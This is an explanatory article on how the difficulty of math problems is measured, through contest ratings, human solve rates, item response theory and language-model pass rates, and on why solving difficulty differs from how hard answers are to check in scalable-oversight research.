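# Measuring the difficulty of math problems, and whether harder problems are harder to supervise

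## Why claims about supervising hard problems depend on how difficulty is measured

The difficulty of a math problem is usually measured by what share of people who try it succeed, or how long they take. Examiners have long used these measures to build tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use them to sort problems into easy and hard ones, so they can study whether people can supervise AI systems on work that the people could not do themselves. But supervision also depends on how hard it is to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Some of the best-known experiments measure only how hard problems are to solve, even though a problem can be very hard to solve and trivial to check.

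### Why anyone would supervise work they cannot do

Developers train language models partly by having people rate the models' answers, then pushing the models towards the kind of answers that were rated highly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use "supervision" to mean the labels, reward signals or critiques that a model receives in this way. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expected it to stop working for models more capable than people, because such models would behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably.

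Researchers call the problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two common definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of using limited human oversight effectively, and Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The constraint is people's time in the first definition and their ability in the second. The 2026 paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

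Mathematics now has both shortages. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of new results from an internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 open problems in the release, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing, and a human referee can easily spend longer on a single paper. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

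### Why the tests use problems with known answers

A label is the information a supervisor attaches to an example. It may be the right answer to a question or a verdict of "correct" or "wrong" on someone else's proposed solution. Ground truth is what is actually right, whatever the supervisor believes. A verifier is any person, model or program that judges whether a proposed solution is correct, and it need not be able to solve the problem itself.

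A supervisor has to solve a problem to label it with the right answer, so problems that are too hard to solve are also too hard to label this way. Judging a finished solution may require much less ability.

A method of supervision is hard to test on tasks that nobody can judge, because nobody can say whether it worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer may train a model on one task and hope that the skill carries over to another, but cannot measure the carry-over directly without a way to evaluate the second task. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post on OpenAI's alignment plans, says that relying on such carry-over is to some extent a "leap of faith on generalization".

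To simulate this situation, researchers use a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". They choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants supervise the model, trying to get reliable work from it without expert help, and the experts score the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with an answer key. Only the experimenter has the key, and can use it to find failures that the participants missed.

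Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want software built but cannot reliably check the code. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate models when no one can supply the right answer, by asking experts only which options are definitely wrong. The paper still validates this method on benchmarks with known answers.

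Mathematics suits this kind of test because its answers are often short and rarely in dispute, but it may be too favourable a case. Bowkis and colleagues place proving a mathematical result among "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. They worry about "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future model, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is systematically flawed. Without further argument, a result from mathematics is weak evidence about fuzzy tasks.

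### From good scores on hard problems to a claim about supervision

Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization train or prompt a model with labelled easy problems only and then test it on hard ones. The reasoning from such a test to a claim about human supervision has four steps:

1. Experimenters sort problems by some measure of difficulty.
2. They supply labels for the easy problems and none for the hard ones.
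3. The model does well on the hard problems, as scored against the hidden answers.
4. They conclude that training can do without supervision where people are unable to give it.

One clear example is *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The training data included solutions and answers for problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The researchers trained a verifier on the easier problems and found that using it to score a second model's attempts at the harder ones improved that model's performance on them. They presented the method as a path to AI systems that "advance beyond the frontier of human supervision", and compared the unlabelled problems to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that mathematicians selected in 2000.

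Steps 1 to 3 are measurements. Step 4 follows from them only if human supervision would fail on the problems in the hard group, and none of the first three steps tests this. People wrote full solutions to the level 4 and 5 problems in MATH, and a grader with such a solution can label a model's answer in seconds. The labels were missing because the experimenters withheld them, whereas no answer key exists for a Millennium problem that is still open.

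In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) define easy and hard data by people's ability to label it correctly, which is the right definition for studying supervision. But they measure difficulty by things like school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps, none of which counts labelling errors. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they could test only on data people had reliably labelled, because scoring required ground truth, and that the results may not extend to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, where almost no amount of human effort yields accurate labels.

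Scoring an experiment on supervision requires someone to know the answers, so its problems cannot be beyond all supervision. They only need to be beyond the supervisors in the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such problems: tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, and research questions that were answered after a model's training data ended. Mathematics offers another source, since a problem-setter can start from the answer. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes and shares only the product knows its factors without having searched for them. In each case, the experimenter can show the supervisors some correct and incorrect solutions and count how often they misjudge them. Sorting problems by competition level does not measure how often supervisors make these mistakes.

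The premise is also in tension with another idea in the same work. Sun and colleagues base their method on the observation that evaluating a solution is easier than generating one. They apply this to models, so the two ideas do not directly contradict each other. But if it also holds for people, then people can check solutions to many problems that they cannot solve, and a high difficulty level is weak evidence that they can no longer supervise.

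Without the premise, steps 1 to 3 still show that a model can do without labels for certain hard problems. This is useful because, as Hase and colleagues point out, labels for hard problems tend to cost more and contain more errors. But these steps are not enough to support a claim about work beyond human judgement.

### A factorization and a count

Take the task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. One way is to divide by each prime in turn, which succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, and a person who happens to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can write down (90 − 7)(90 + 7) at once. The solving difficulty, meaning how hard it is for a stated group to produce a correct solution, therefore varies a great deal with what the solver knows. The check does not. Whoever proposes 83 and 97, and however they found them, one multiplication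 settles the matter:

83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

The gap between solving and checking widens with larger numbers. No published method can factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, but a laptop can multiply the primes instantly. A set of such problems would rank as extremely hard by any measure based on solving. A supervisor with a calculator program would still check every answer correctly, so success on the set would provide no evidence about doing without supervision.

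Counting problems can behave quite differently. The Dedekind numbers count certain rules that answer "true" or "false" for every subset of a set of *n* things. The one condition is that a rule which answers "true" for some subset must go on answering "true" when more things join it. For two things, x and y, there are six such rules:

- one that is never true;
- one that is true only for {x, y};
- one that is true for every subset containing x;
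- one that is true for every subset containing y;
- one that is true for every subset except the empty one;
- one that is always true.

The Dedekind number for *n* = 3 is 20. For *n* = 8 it has 23 digits, and mathematicians took another 32 years to find the number for *n* = 9.

*A computation of D(9) using FPGA Supercomputing* (Van Hirtum, De Causmaecker and colleagues, 2023) reports a 42-digit value for D(9), which took specialised chips about 47,000 hours to compute. The digits alone do not show that the value is correct, but the team had three partial checks. The same general code gave the correct values for smaller cases. The result also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 210, as a theorem requires, but nearly all the terms in the sum were divisible by 210, so many possible mistakes would not have changed the remainder. Finally, an estimation formula gave a figure less than half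 as large as the computed value, which is about as close as the formula usually comes for odd *n*.

The team worried that a stray particle might flip a bit in a chip. They used a manufacturer's example error rate to estimate the chance of at least one such event at about 20%, and Van Hirtum later gave a figure of 25 to 30% in Scientific American's *Mathematicians Discover Long-Sought ‘Dedekind Number’*. They had saved 490 million intermediate results, each of which an ordinary processor could recompute. Checking a sample would expose a faulty method but would almost certainly miss one flipped bit. Recomputing all of them on a single 128-core machine would take at least 150 years, based on the team's timings, so they began a second full run.

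Confirmation came sooner, from Christian Jäkel in Dresden, who had used an entirely different method and reached the same 42 digits. Jäkel had also been unable to rule out a bug in the program and had expected to wait perhaps ten years for someone to repeat the calculation, so each count served as a check on the other. When a solution is only a total, as here, checking it can take about as much work as finding it, and a supervisor who could not have done the count cannot confirm it either.

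A difficulty scale built on solving would put large factorizations and large Dedekind numbers side by side at the top.

### Four meanings of "hard"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "hard". A paper that calls a problem hard may mean that few people solve it, but that depends on who is tested. Bowman and colleagues gave the same 100 specialised exam questions to five participants. One of them, working alone, got 84% right, while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers reasonably left the strong participant out of the results because their design required people who lacked the relevant knowledge.

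A problem can also be hard because it takes a long time. In a second task, the same team asked participants questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Most college-educated adults can answer these questions after reading for 15 to 30 minutes. Participants had five minutes, and four of the five averaged 49%. A time limit makes an easy problem hard without changing its content, and a supervisor with more time would recover the lost accuracy.

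In other papers, a problem is hard if few AI models solve it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, note that language models can struggle with tasks people find easy, such as counting. They also tabulated five earlier studies of training across difficulty levels under the heading "Difficult for whom?". Two measured difficulty for people, one measured it for models, and two measured both. Studies that appear to disagree about hard problems may therefore have studied different problems.

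The meaning of "harder to supervise" most directly relevant to step 4 is that judges make mistakes about proposed solutions. Supervision hardness is how much judges err or disagree about a given solution, or how much time or expertise they need to judge it correctly. Like solving difficulty, it is relative, and it depends on the judge and the judge's tools. It also depends on the solution, because one wrong answer to a question can be clumsy and another polished. Bowkis and colleagues include compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models already make.

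How hard a proof is to check can depend greatly on whether a person or a program checks it. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture and one of the Millennium problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, which no human referee could work through in a reasonable time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the real conjecture. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann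 Hypothesis* (2026) could certify this within a day because experts had already vetted that statement in Lean's shared mathematical library.

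## Difficulty measured on people: assigned levels and solve rates

Researchers can measure how hard a math problem is for people by having someone who knows the subject assign it a level, or by calculating the share of people who solve it, called the human solve rate. Much of the data of both kinds comes from American school competitions.

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs a series of increasingly difficult competitions. Middle-school students take the AMC 8, and older students take the AMC 10 or AMC 12. The AMC 10 has 25 multiple-choice questions, according to *AMC 10* on the wiki of the training company Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). High scorers on the AMC 10 and 12 are invited to the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The strongest go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior version, the USAJMO, where they write full proofs,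 and a few reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a separate competition, with an easier round in November and a harder one in February.

### Levels taken from contests

The difficulty levels in MATH, 1 to 5, follow those of AoPS (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). In *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) say they believe the problems came from an older version of Alcumus, AoPS's online practice system.

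MATH assigns levels separately within each of seven subjects, from 1 for the problems people find easiest to 5 for those they find hardest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 4 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem. Sun and colleagues treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, so they would class the prealgebra problem as hard and the precalculus problem as easy.

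The top level also covers a wide range of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues give the first problems of an AMC 8 as typical of level 1, and put AIME problems at level 5. According to AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, the first few AIME questions are about as hard as the AMC 12, and the last ones are extremely difficult by comparison.

AoPS users maintain another scale, from 1 to 10, that covers many competitions. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* assigns a rating to each contest and to each stretch of the paper:

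| Problems | Rating |
|---|---|
| AMC 8, problems 1 to 12 | 1 to 1.5 |
| AMC 10, problems 11 to 20 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| AMC 12, problems 11 to 20 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| AIME, problems 1 to 5 | 3 |
| AIME, problems 13 to 15 | 6 |
| IMO, an average problem 3 or 6 | 9 |

A rating of this kind exists before anyone has seen the problem. Problem 14 of next year's AIME is already a 6.

The wiki's editors ask readers to help improve the ratings, and warn that many are "not directly comparable" because contests have different rules. Some of the ratings also conflict. AIME problem 10 is rated 4 in the general description of the scale and 5 in the list of contests. Since about 2020, the AMC 10 and AMC 12 have shared roughly half their questions, which appear up to three places later on the AMC 10. A question that is number 15 on the AMC 12 and number 17 on the AMC 10 is therefore rated 2.5 to 3.5 as an AMC 12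 question and 1.5 to 2.5 as an AMC 10 question.

Newer datasets use these ratings too. For HARP, Yue and colleagues collected 5,409 problems from the MAA's contests and sorted them into six levels, guided by the AoPS contest ratings. They found 781 short-answer problems that probably also appear in MATH. Most of those rated level 5 in MATH are only level 3 or 4 in HARP. Both datasets could be right, because level 5 in MATH marks the hardest problems within a subject, whereas HARP's levels compare contests with one another. But results on "level 5 problems" are hard to interpret unless the paper names the dataset.

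Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*, wanted a rating for each of their 4,428 olympiad-style problems because they considered a contest's difficulty and popularity too crude a guide. Where the AoPS page covered a contest, however, they copied its rating. For the other contests, they showed the language model GPT-4o some rated examples and had it rate the problems. They were reassured that the resulting ratings put the contests in much the same order as their earlier sorting into five tiers. But they had consulted the same AoPS page for that sorting, so the agreement is weak evidence for either the ratings or the tiers.

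Even crude ratings can track how people perform. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between AoPS levels and human scores on 360 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

### Grades, cognitive skills and counted steps

Outside competitions, labels tend to come from schools or from the text of the problem. Hase and colleagues used six measures of difficulty for people, on science, trivia and mathematics questions:

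- **School grade.** On one set of science questions, grades 3 to 5 were easy and grade 8 was hard. On another set, high school was easy and college was hard.
- **Expert rating.** An expert gave each question a score from 1 to 3.
- **Cognitive skill.** This uses a scale that Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. In rising order, the skills are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating.
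- **Words in the question.** The shortest 30% were easy and the longest 30% were hard.
- **Characters in the answer.** The cutoffs were the same as for words.
- **Steps in a worked solution.** For grade-school word problems, two or three steps were easy and six to eleven were hard.

These measures are all easy to collect, but each can be very inaccurate for a single problem. A grade level mostly reflects when schools teach a topic. Bloom's scale classifies the kind of thinking a problem requires, so multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and multiplying a pair of ten-digit numbers both count as applying a known method, though people get the larger product wrong far more often. Short problems can also be hard. Fermat's last theorem takes one sentence to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

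Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIDE* that shortcuts distort step counts and that the counts ignore how laborious the arithmetic is, even though they look more mathematical. For example, the step count for factorizing 8051 depends on whether the annotator's solution tried each prime in turn or used the difference of two squares.

### Rating one problem at a time

The research group Epoch AI uses the AoPS ratings alongside a finer scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US IMO team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates individual olympiad problems from 0M to 60M in steps of 5M. A 5M problem is about the easiest that could appear at an IMO, only a handful of students usually solve a 45M problem, and a high-school student could not finish a 60M problem in a 4.5-hour exam.

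Chen explains in unusual detail what goes into a rating. The ratings assume a well-trained student, and a table lists what such a student should have met by each level. The table puts projective geometry at 15M, for example, so a problem that is immediate with it and laborious without it gets 15M. Fiddly details raise a rating even when the main idea is routine, because Chen thinks students should produce complete solutions. A problem with several quite different solutions tends to be easier than any one of them would suggest. Chen considers solution length a poor guide to difficulty, though somebody usually stumbles on a very short solution, however tricky it is.

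Problems that get the same label because of their position can differ widely in difficulty. Between 2000 and 2024, Chen's ratings for the third problem of the IMO range from 25M, the middle of the scale, to 45M. In 2015, Chen rated the third problem 25M and the second 30M.

They are still one person's opinion, and Chen tells readers not to take them seriously. Chen also quotes the problem-setter Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem can go from impossible to trivial for a student who has solved a related one in training. People who assign levels have also usually seen the solution. Chen writes that the committee that selects IMO problems thinks about them for days or weeks and comes to see them as much easier than they are.

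The scale stops being usable at research level. A result whose proof fills a 15-page paper might get 60M, but Chen would not rate Fermat's last theorem at all. Yue and colleagues describe FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark, as hundreds of problems that take even experts many hours. Nobody runs an annual exam with thousands of entrants at that level, so difficulty labels for such problems have to rely on a few specialists' judgement.

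### From solve rates to a common scale

The MAA publishes the percentage of entrants who answered each AMC and AIME problem correctly. HMMT publishes each person's or team's score on each problem, from which anyone can calculate a percentage. Test designers call this percentage the "item difficulty", which is confusing because a high percentage means an easy problem.

A solve rate depends on who attempts the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random MATH problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculators. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips.

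To compare problems that different groups attempted, a statistician has to separate the ability of the solvers from the difficulty of the problem. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way to do this. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability *P* that a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Only the gap between θ and β matters. When they are equal, the person has an even chance. For a person with θ = 0 and a problem with β = 1,

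P = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 1 / 3.72 ≈ 0.27.

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a person with θ = 2 would solve the same problem with probability 0.73.

On a multiple-choice paper, people can also be lucky. A version of the model with guessing adds a probability *c* of getting the answer right by luck alone:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If people guess blindly among five options, the chance of guessing correctly, *c*, is 0.2. Someone with a 27% chance of solving the open version of a question then has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.42 chance of answering the five-option version correctly. A 42% solve rate on a five-option question can therefore indicate the same difficulty as a 27% solve rate on an open one.

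Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used item response theory (IRT) to put 3,975 problems from the AMC, AIME and HMMT on one difficulty scale. They compared several IRT models, including one with a parameter for how sharply each problem separates strong solvers from weak ones, and chose a model whose only problem parameters are difficulty and guessing.

Their data contained one solve rate per problem, with no record of which entrants solved which problems. Within a single contest, IRT can add little to such data. If every entrant had ability 0 and nobody guessed, the Rasch model would convert a solve rate *p* into a difficulty β = ln((1 − p) / p), and ranking the problems by difficulty would give the same order as ranking them by solve rate, from highest to lowest.

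The difficult part is putting different contests on one scale. Ding and colleagues assumed that students who enter a given level of contest are equally able from year to year. They used the AoPS ratings as a reference standard to compare different contests, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. An AMC 10 question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scored 0.134. An HMMT question scored 0.784. It asks how many different whole numbers a 16 × 16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four different numbers. The scores are positions on the scale and can't be read directly as probabilities.

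So the scale relies on counts to compare problems within a contest, and partly on opinion to compare problems from different contests. Ding and colleagues also compare four of their estimates with the AoPS ratings and find that they fit, but they used those ratings as the reference for the scale, so a fit was likely.

Questions that appear on both the AMC 10 and the AMC 12 would link the two tests' difficulty scales more reliably. If 40% of AMC 10 entrants and 60% of AMC 12 entrants solved the same question, the Rasch model would put the AMC 12 group about 0.8 units of ability higher, assuming everyone within a group is equally able. Researchers could then shift all the AMC 12 difficulties by that amount without consulting a wiki.

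The Rasch model makes the stronger assumption that every solver, whatever they have studied, is more likely to solve a problem with a lower β than one with a higher β. Chen reports that on every exam somebody finds the second problem easier than the first. Chance could explain some of these cases, but problems really do rank differently in difficulty for a student who has trained in geometry and neglected number theory, and a single number per problem cannot represent that.

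### Ratings that update with each attempt

It is reasonable to assume that a person's ability stays fixed during an exam of a few hours, but people who practise on a website for months get better. For chess puzzles and programming problems, Ding and colleagues used difficulty ratings from Glicko-2, a rating system best known from chess. Glicko-2 can treat every attempt as a game between a person and a problem. If the person succeeds, their rating goes up and the problem's goes down.

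Ratings change more when the result is more surprising. The formula for the expected score has the same form as the Rasch model. If both ratings are well established, a person rated one unit below a problem has an expected score of about 0.27, so a success exceeds it by 0.73 and a failure falls short by 0.27. Glicko-2 also keeps a deviation for each rating, which shrinks as results come in, and a volatility, which is larger for players with erratic results.

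Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* does something similar for school mathematics, listing ratings that change as people attempt the problems on a training site. These users chose to practise, and some may have seen the problems before, so their results may differ from those of exam entrants.

### What else changes a solve rate

Differences in who took each test distort comparisons of solve rates the most. Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical AMC entrant has ability 0 and a typical AIME entrant has ability 2. An AIME problem that half the entrants solve then has difficulty β = 2, and a typical AMC entrant would have only a 12% chance of solving it. An AMC problem with the same 50% solve rate has β = 0, ignoring guessing. Ranking the two problems by their published solve rates would rate them as equally hard.

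The contestants also vary from year to year, as Chen notes of the IMO, and exam papers vary too. The MAA may set different qualifying marks for different versions of an exam if their score distributions differ significantly. In HMMT's team rounds, teams solve the problems together, so a problem that half the teams solved may be much too hard for half the individual contestants.

Answer options help entrants in ways that the guessing formula doesn't account for. The editors of the AoPS Wiki rate AMC problems as if there were no options, because people can use the options as hints. Ding and colleagues removed the options from their AMC problems, but the solve rates came from students who had them. Yue and colleagues measured the effect on a 2024 language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It answered 64.2% of a set of problems correctly without options and about 80% with them. Guessing at random on the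 problems it could not solve would have raised its score to only 71%.

For people there is also an error in the other direction, because a guessing rate of 0.2 overstates how often they get a question right by luck on the AMC 10 and 12. These contests have long given 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer. A blind guess among the five options earns 1.2 points on average, so sensible entrants leave a question blank rather than guess blindly.

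Blanks cause more trouble near the end of an exam, because the published percentage includes everyone who sat the exam, even those who never reached the question. If 40% of entrants attempt problem 14 and half of those solve it, the solve rate is 20%. For a group of ability 0, that corresponds to β = 1.4, while the 50% rate among those who tried corresponds to β = 0. The people who got that far are probably stronger than average, so the right value of β is somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the published percentage alone.

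Time limits make this worse, and they differ greatly between contests. AIME entrants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. In the contest's first two years, 1983 and 1984, they had 10 minutes per problem. The USA Mathematical Talent Search gives students a month and lets them use books, the internet and their own computer programs. Most of its problems have AoPS ratings of 4 to 6, the same range as the last two-thirds of the AIME.

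Chen rates both the second and third problems of the 2017 IMO at 40M, but contestants averaged 2.304 out of 7 points on the second and 0.042 on the third, about 55 times lower.

Chen blames the marking scheme for the high average on the second problem. Students earned a point just for stating some easily found solutions to the equation, and many got four or five points without coming close to a full solution. The same problem took so much time that few students had any left for the third, which looked frightening and offered almost no partial credit. When Chen later gave the third problem to students on its own, many of them solved it. Chen admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and a US olympiad coach's students are hardly typical of IMO entrants. Still, the explanation is plausible, and an IRT model fitted only to the scores could not reveal it.

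Chen still finds statistics useful in some cases. Chen solved the first problem of the 2005 IMO very quickly, partly from knowing a similar one, but the records showed that many strong countries had students who missed it. The problem came first in the paper, so neither exhaustion nor intimidation could explain the failures, and Chen raised its rating to 20M.

### Judging leaves no trace in these records

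Entrants in the AMC and AIME submit a letter or a whole number, which is checked against an answer key. Nobody reads their solutions, so the solve rates give no information about how hard a solution is to judge.

Some of the proofs that Olympiad markers read must be hard to assess, but the statistics include only the final score the markers agreed on. They do not show how often two markers disagreed at first, how often a flawed proof got full marks, or how long the marking took. The 2017 average shows that a generous marking scheme raises scores, but not whether markers applied the scheme correctly.

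Assigned levels also don't record how certain people are of their final answer or whether people of similar expertise disagree. Hase and colleagues list lower certainty and such disagreement among the things that can make a problem hard, but none of their six measures for people records either one.

Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring how well people judge answers. Some of their reference answers came from posts on the AoPS forum, which can be wrong, so four annotators checked 1,100 of these problems, with two on each. Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.7%, and 97.3% in a sample of 150 after removing the inconsistent cases. Both figures pool problems of every level, so we can't tell from them whether the annotators made more mistakes on problems rated 9 than on problems rated 4. A researcher would need to know this before using the ratings as a guide to supervision.

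Cleaning a dataset also removes some of the best evidence on whether harder problems are harder to supervise. Yue and colleagues discarded any problem whose posted solutions gave different answers, and Gao and colleagues did the same with conflicting answers from the forum. Ding and colleagues left out proofs and any problem with more than one correct answer. These choices are sensible for a test that a computer has to mark, but disagreement about the answer is a sign that a problem is hard to label, and proofs take the most work to check. Many of the problems left at the top of these scales are ones that few people can solve but almost anyone could mark with an answer key.

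## Difficulty estimated from the performance of language models

Researchers can have a language model attempt a problem hundreds of times, even if no exam has ever used that problem. If they have an answer key, they can use the number of correct attempts to measure difficulty. This is much cheaper than recruiting students, but the score measures how difficult the problem is for the models that attempted it, and it may be very inaccurate for the hardest problems.

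### One model, many attempts

The simplest estimate is the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that end in the right answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 64 attempts per problem from each model it studied.

If a model has a true probability *p* of solving a problem and makes *K* independent attempts, the standard error of its pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). For *p* = 0.5 and *K* = 64, this is √(0.25/64), or about 0.06. An observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 62%. Two problems with true rates of 45% and 55% would be ranked in the wrong order roughly one time in ten.

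The formula is no help when a model never succeeds, because putting in an observed rate of zero gives an error of zero. A better question is how high the true rate could be if 64 failures in a row still had a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^64 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046.

A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost always fail all 64. The first problem is 10,000 times easier by success rate, but 64 attempts will often fail to distinguish the two. Similarly, a model that succeeds in all 64 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 4.6%.

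| Attempts | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Highest plausible true rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 0.04 | 2.3% |

Many training methods sort problems by difficulty using only 8 or 16 attempts at each. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem that a model solves 5% of the time. The model has a 66% chance of failing all of its first 8 attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

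Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, estimated how many attempts per problem it takes to label problems as hard reliably. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 MATH problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two evaluations of the model as the share of problems labelled hard by both, out of those labelled hard by at least one. They predicted an agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 attempts, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. These numbers apply to one model and one threshold, and they depend on how many problems lie near the threshold.

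Difficulty estimates also depend on how researchers combine the attempts. When Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 attempts into one estimate, two evaluations agreed at 0.88. When they split the same attempts into four blocks and counted a problem as hard only if it was hard in all four, agreement fell to 0.79. They also examined 218 problems that an earlier study's rule would exclude because at least one training run had no successes on them. In a later test of 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of these problems at least once.

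A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) set aside 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all 128 attempts. In 128 new attempts at each problem, the model solved 19% of them. Some of these successes may be marking errors, because a language model marked the answers. If it accepted one in every 1,000 wrong answers, the solver would be credited with about 12% of the problems from these errors alone.

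The problems were also easier for Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 6.2% of them on a single attempt, compared with 0.23% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B solved 39% of the problems within 128 attempts when Labiad and colleagues gave it hints from a smaller model trained to write them. The hints very rarely contained the answer. A pass rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) treats difficulty as depending on the problem, the model and the length of response allowed. When gpt-oss-120b attempted 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano had not solved every time, 32.3% moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". With only eight attempts per problem, some would have moved even if GPT-5-nano had tried again. Problems also looked harder under a shorter length limit, because a model that reaches the limit before answering fails even if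 its reasoning was correct up to that point.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes between getting at least one of several attempts right and having the most common answer be right. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In 64 attempts, it will almost certainly find the right answer at least once, but its most common answer will usually be wrong.

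### Averaging over a pool of models

To make the score less dependent on one model, Zhou and colleagues averaged the pass rates of GPT-4o and 14 openly available models on each of 2,347 math problems. They call this average "difficulty", although a high value means an easy problem. Each average uses 960 attempts, so its sampling error is at most about 0.016. The choice of models adds much more uncertainty than sampling does.

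In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of models matters. They measured difficulty as the share of eight models that got a problem wrong, then split the eight into two groups of four and compared the groups' rankings of the same problems. The correlation was 0.849 on 500 AMC problems from Easy2Hard-Bench but only 0.519 on 500 problems from HARP. Ties probably explain part of the disagreement, since four models with one answer each can produce only five different scores. Still, many of the HARP problems rated hard by one group would not have been rated hard by the other.

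A plain average also gives every model the same weight. Li and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a difficulty score should depend on how capable the failing models are. If five of 15 models fail a problem, it may matter whether they are the five weakest or the five strongest, because failures by the strongest might indicate a trap in the question or a mistake in the answer key.

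### Thousands of leaderboard models as the students

The solvers in item response theory (IRT) can also be language models. Kordi and colleagues used test results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site, for 4,437 models on 1,324 MATH problems and 5,870 models on 1,319 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each dataset, they fitted the Rasch model, ranked the problems by estimated difficulty, and divided the ranking into ten equal groups.

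The leaderboard used only level 5 problems from MATH, so even the "easiest" tenth of MATH problems in this study have the dataset's highest difficulty label.

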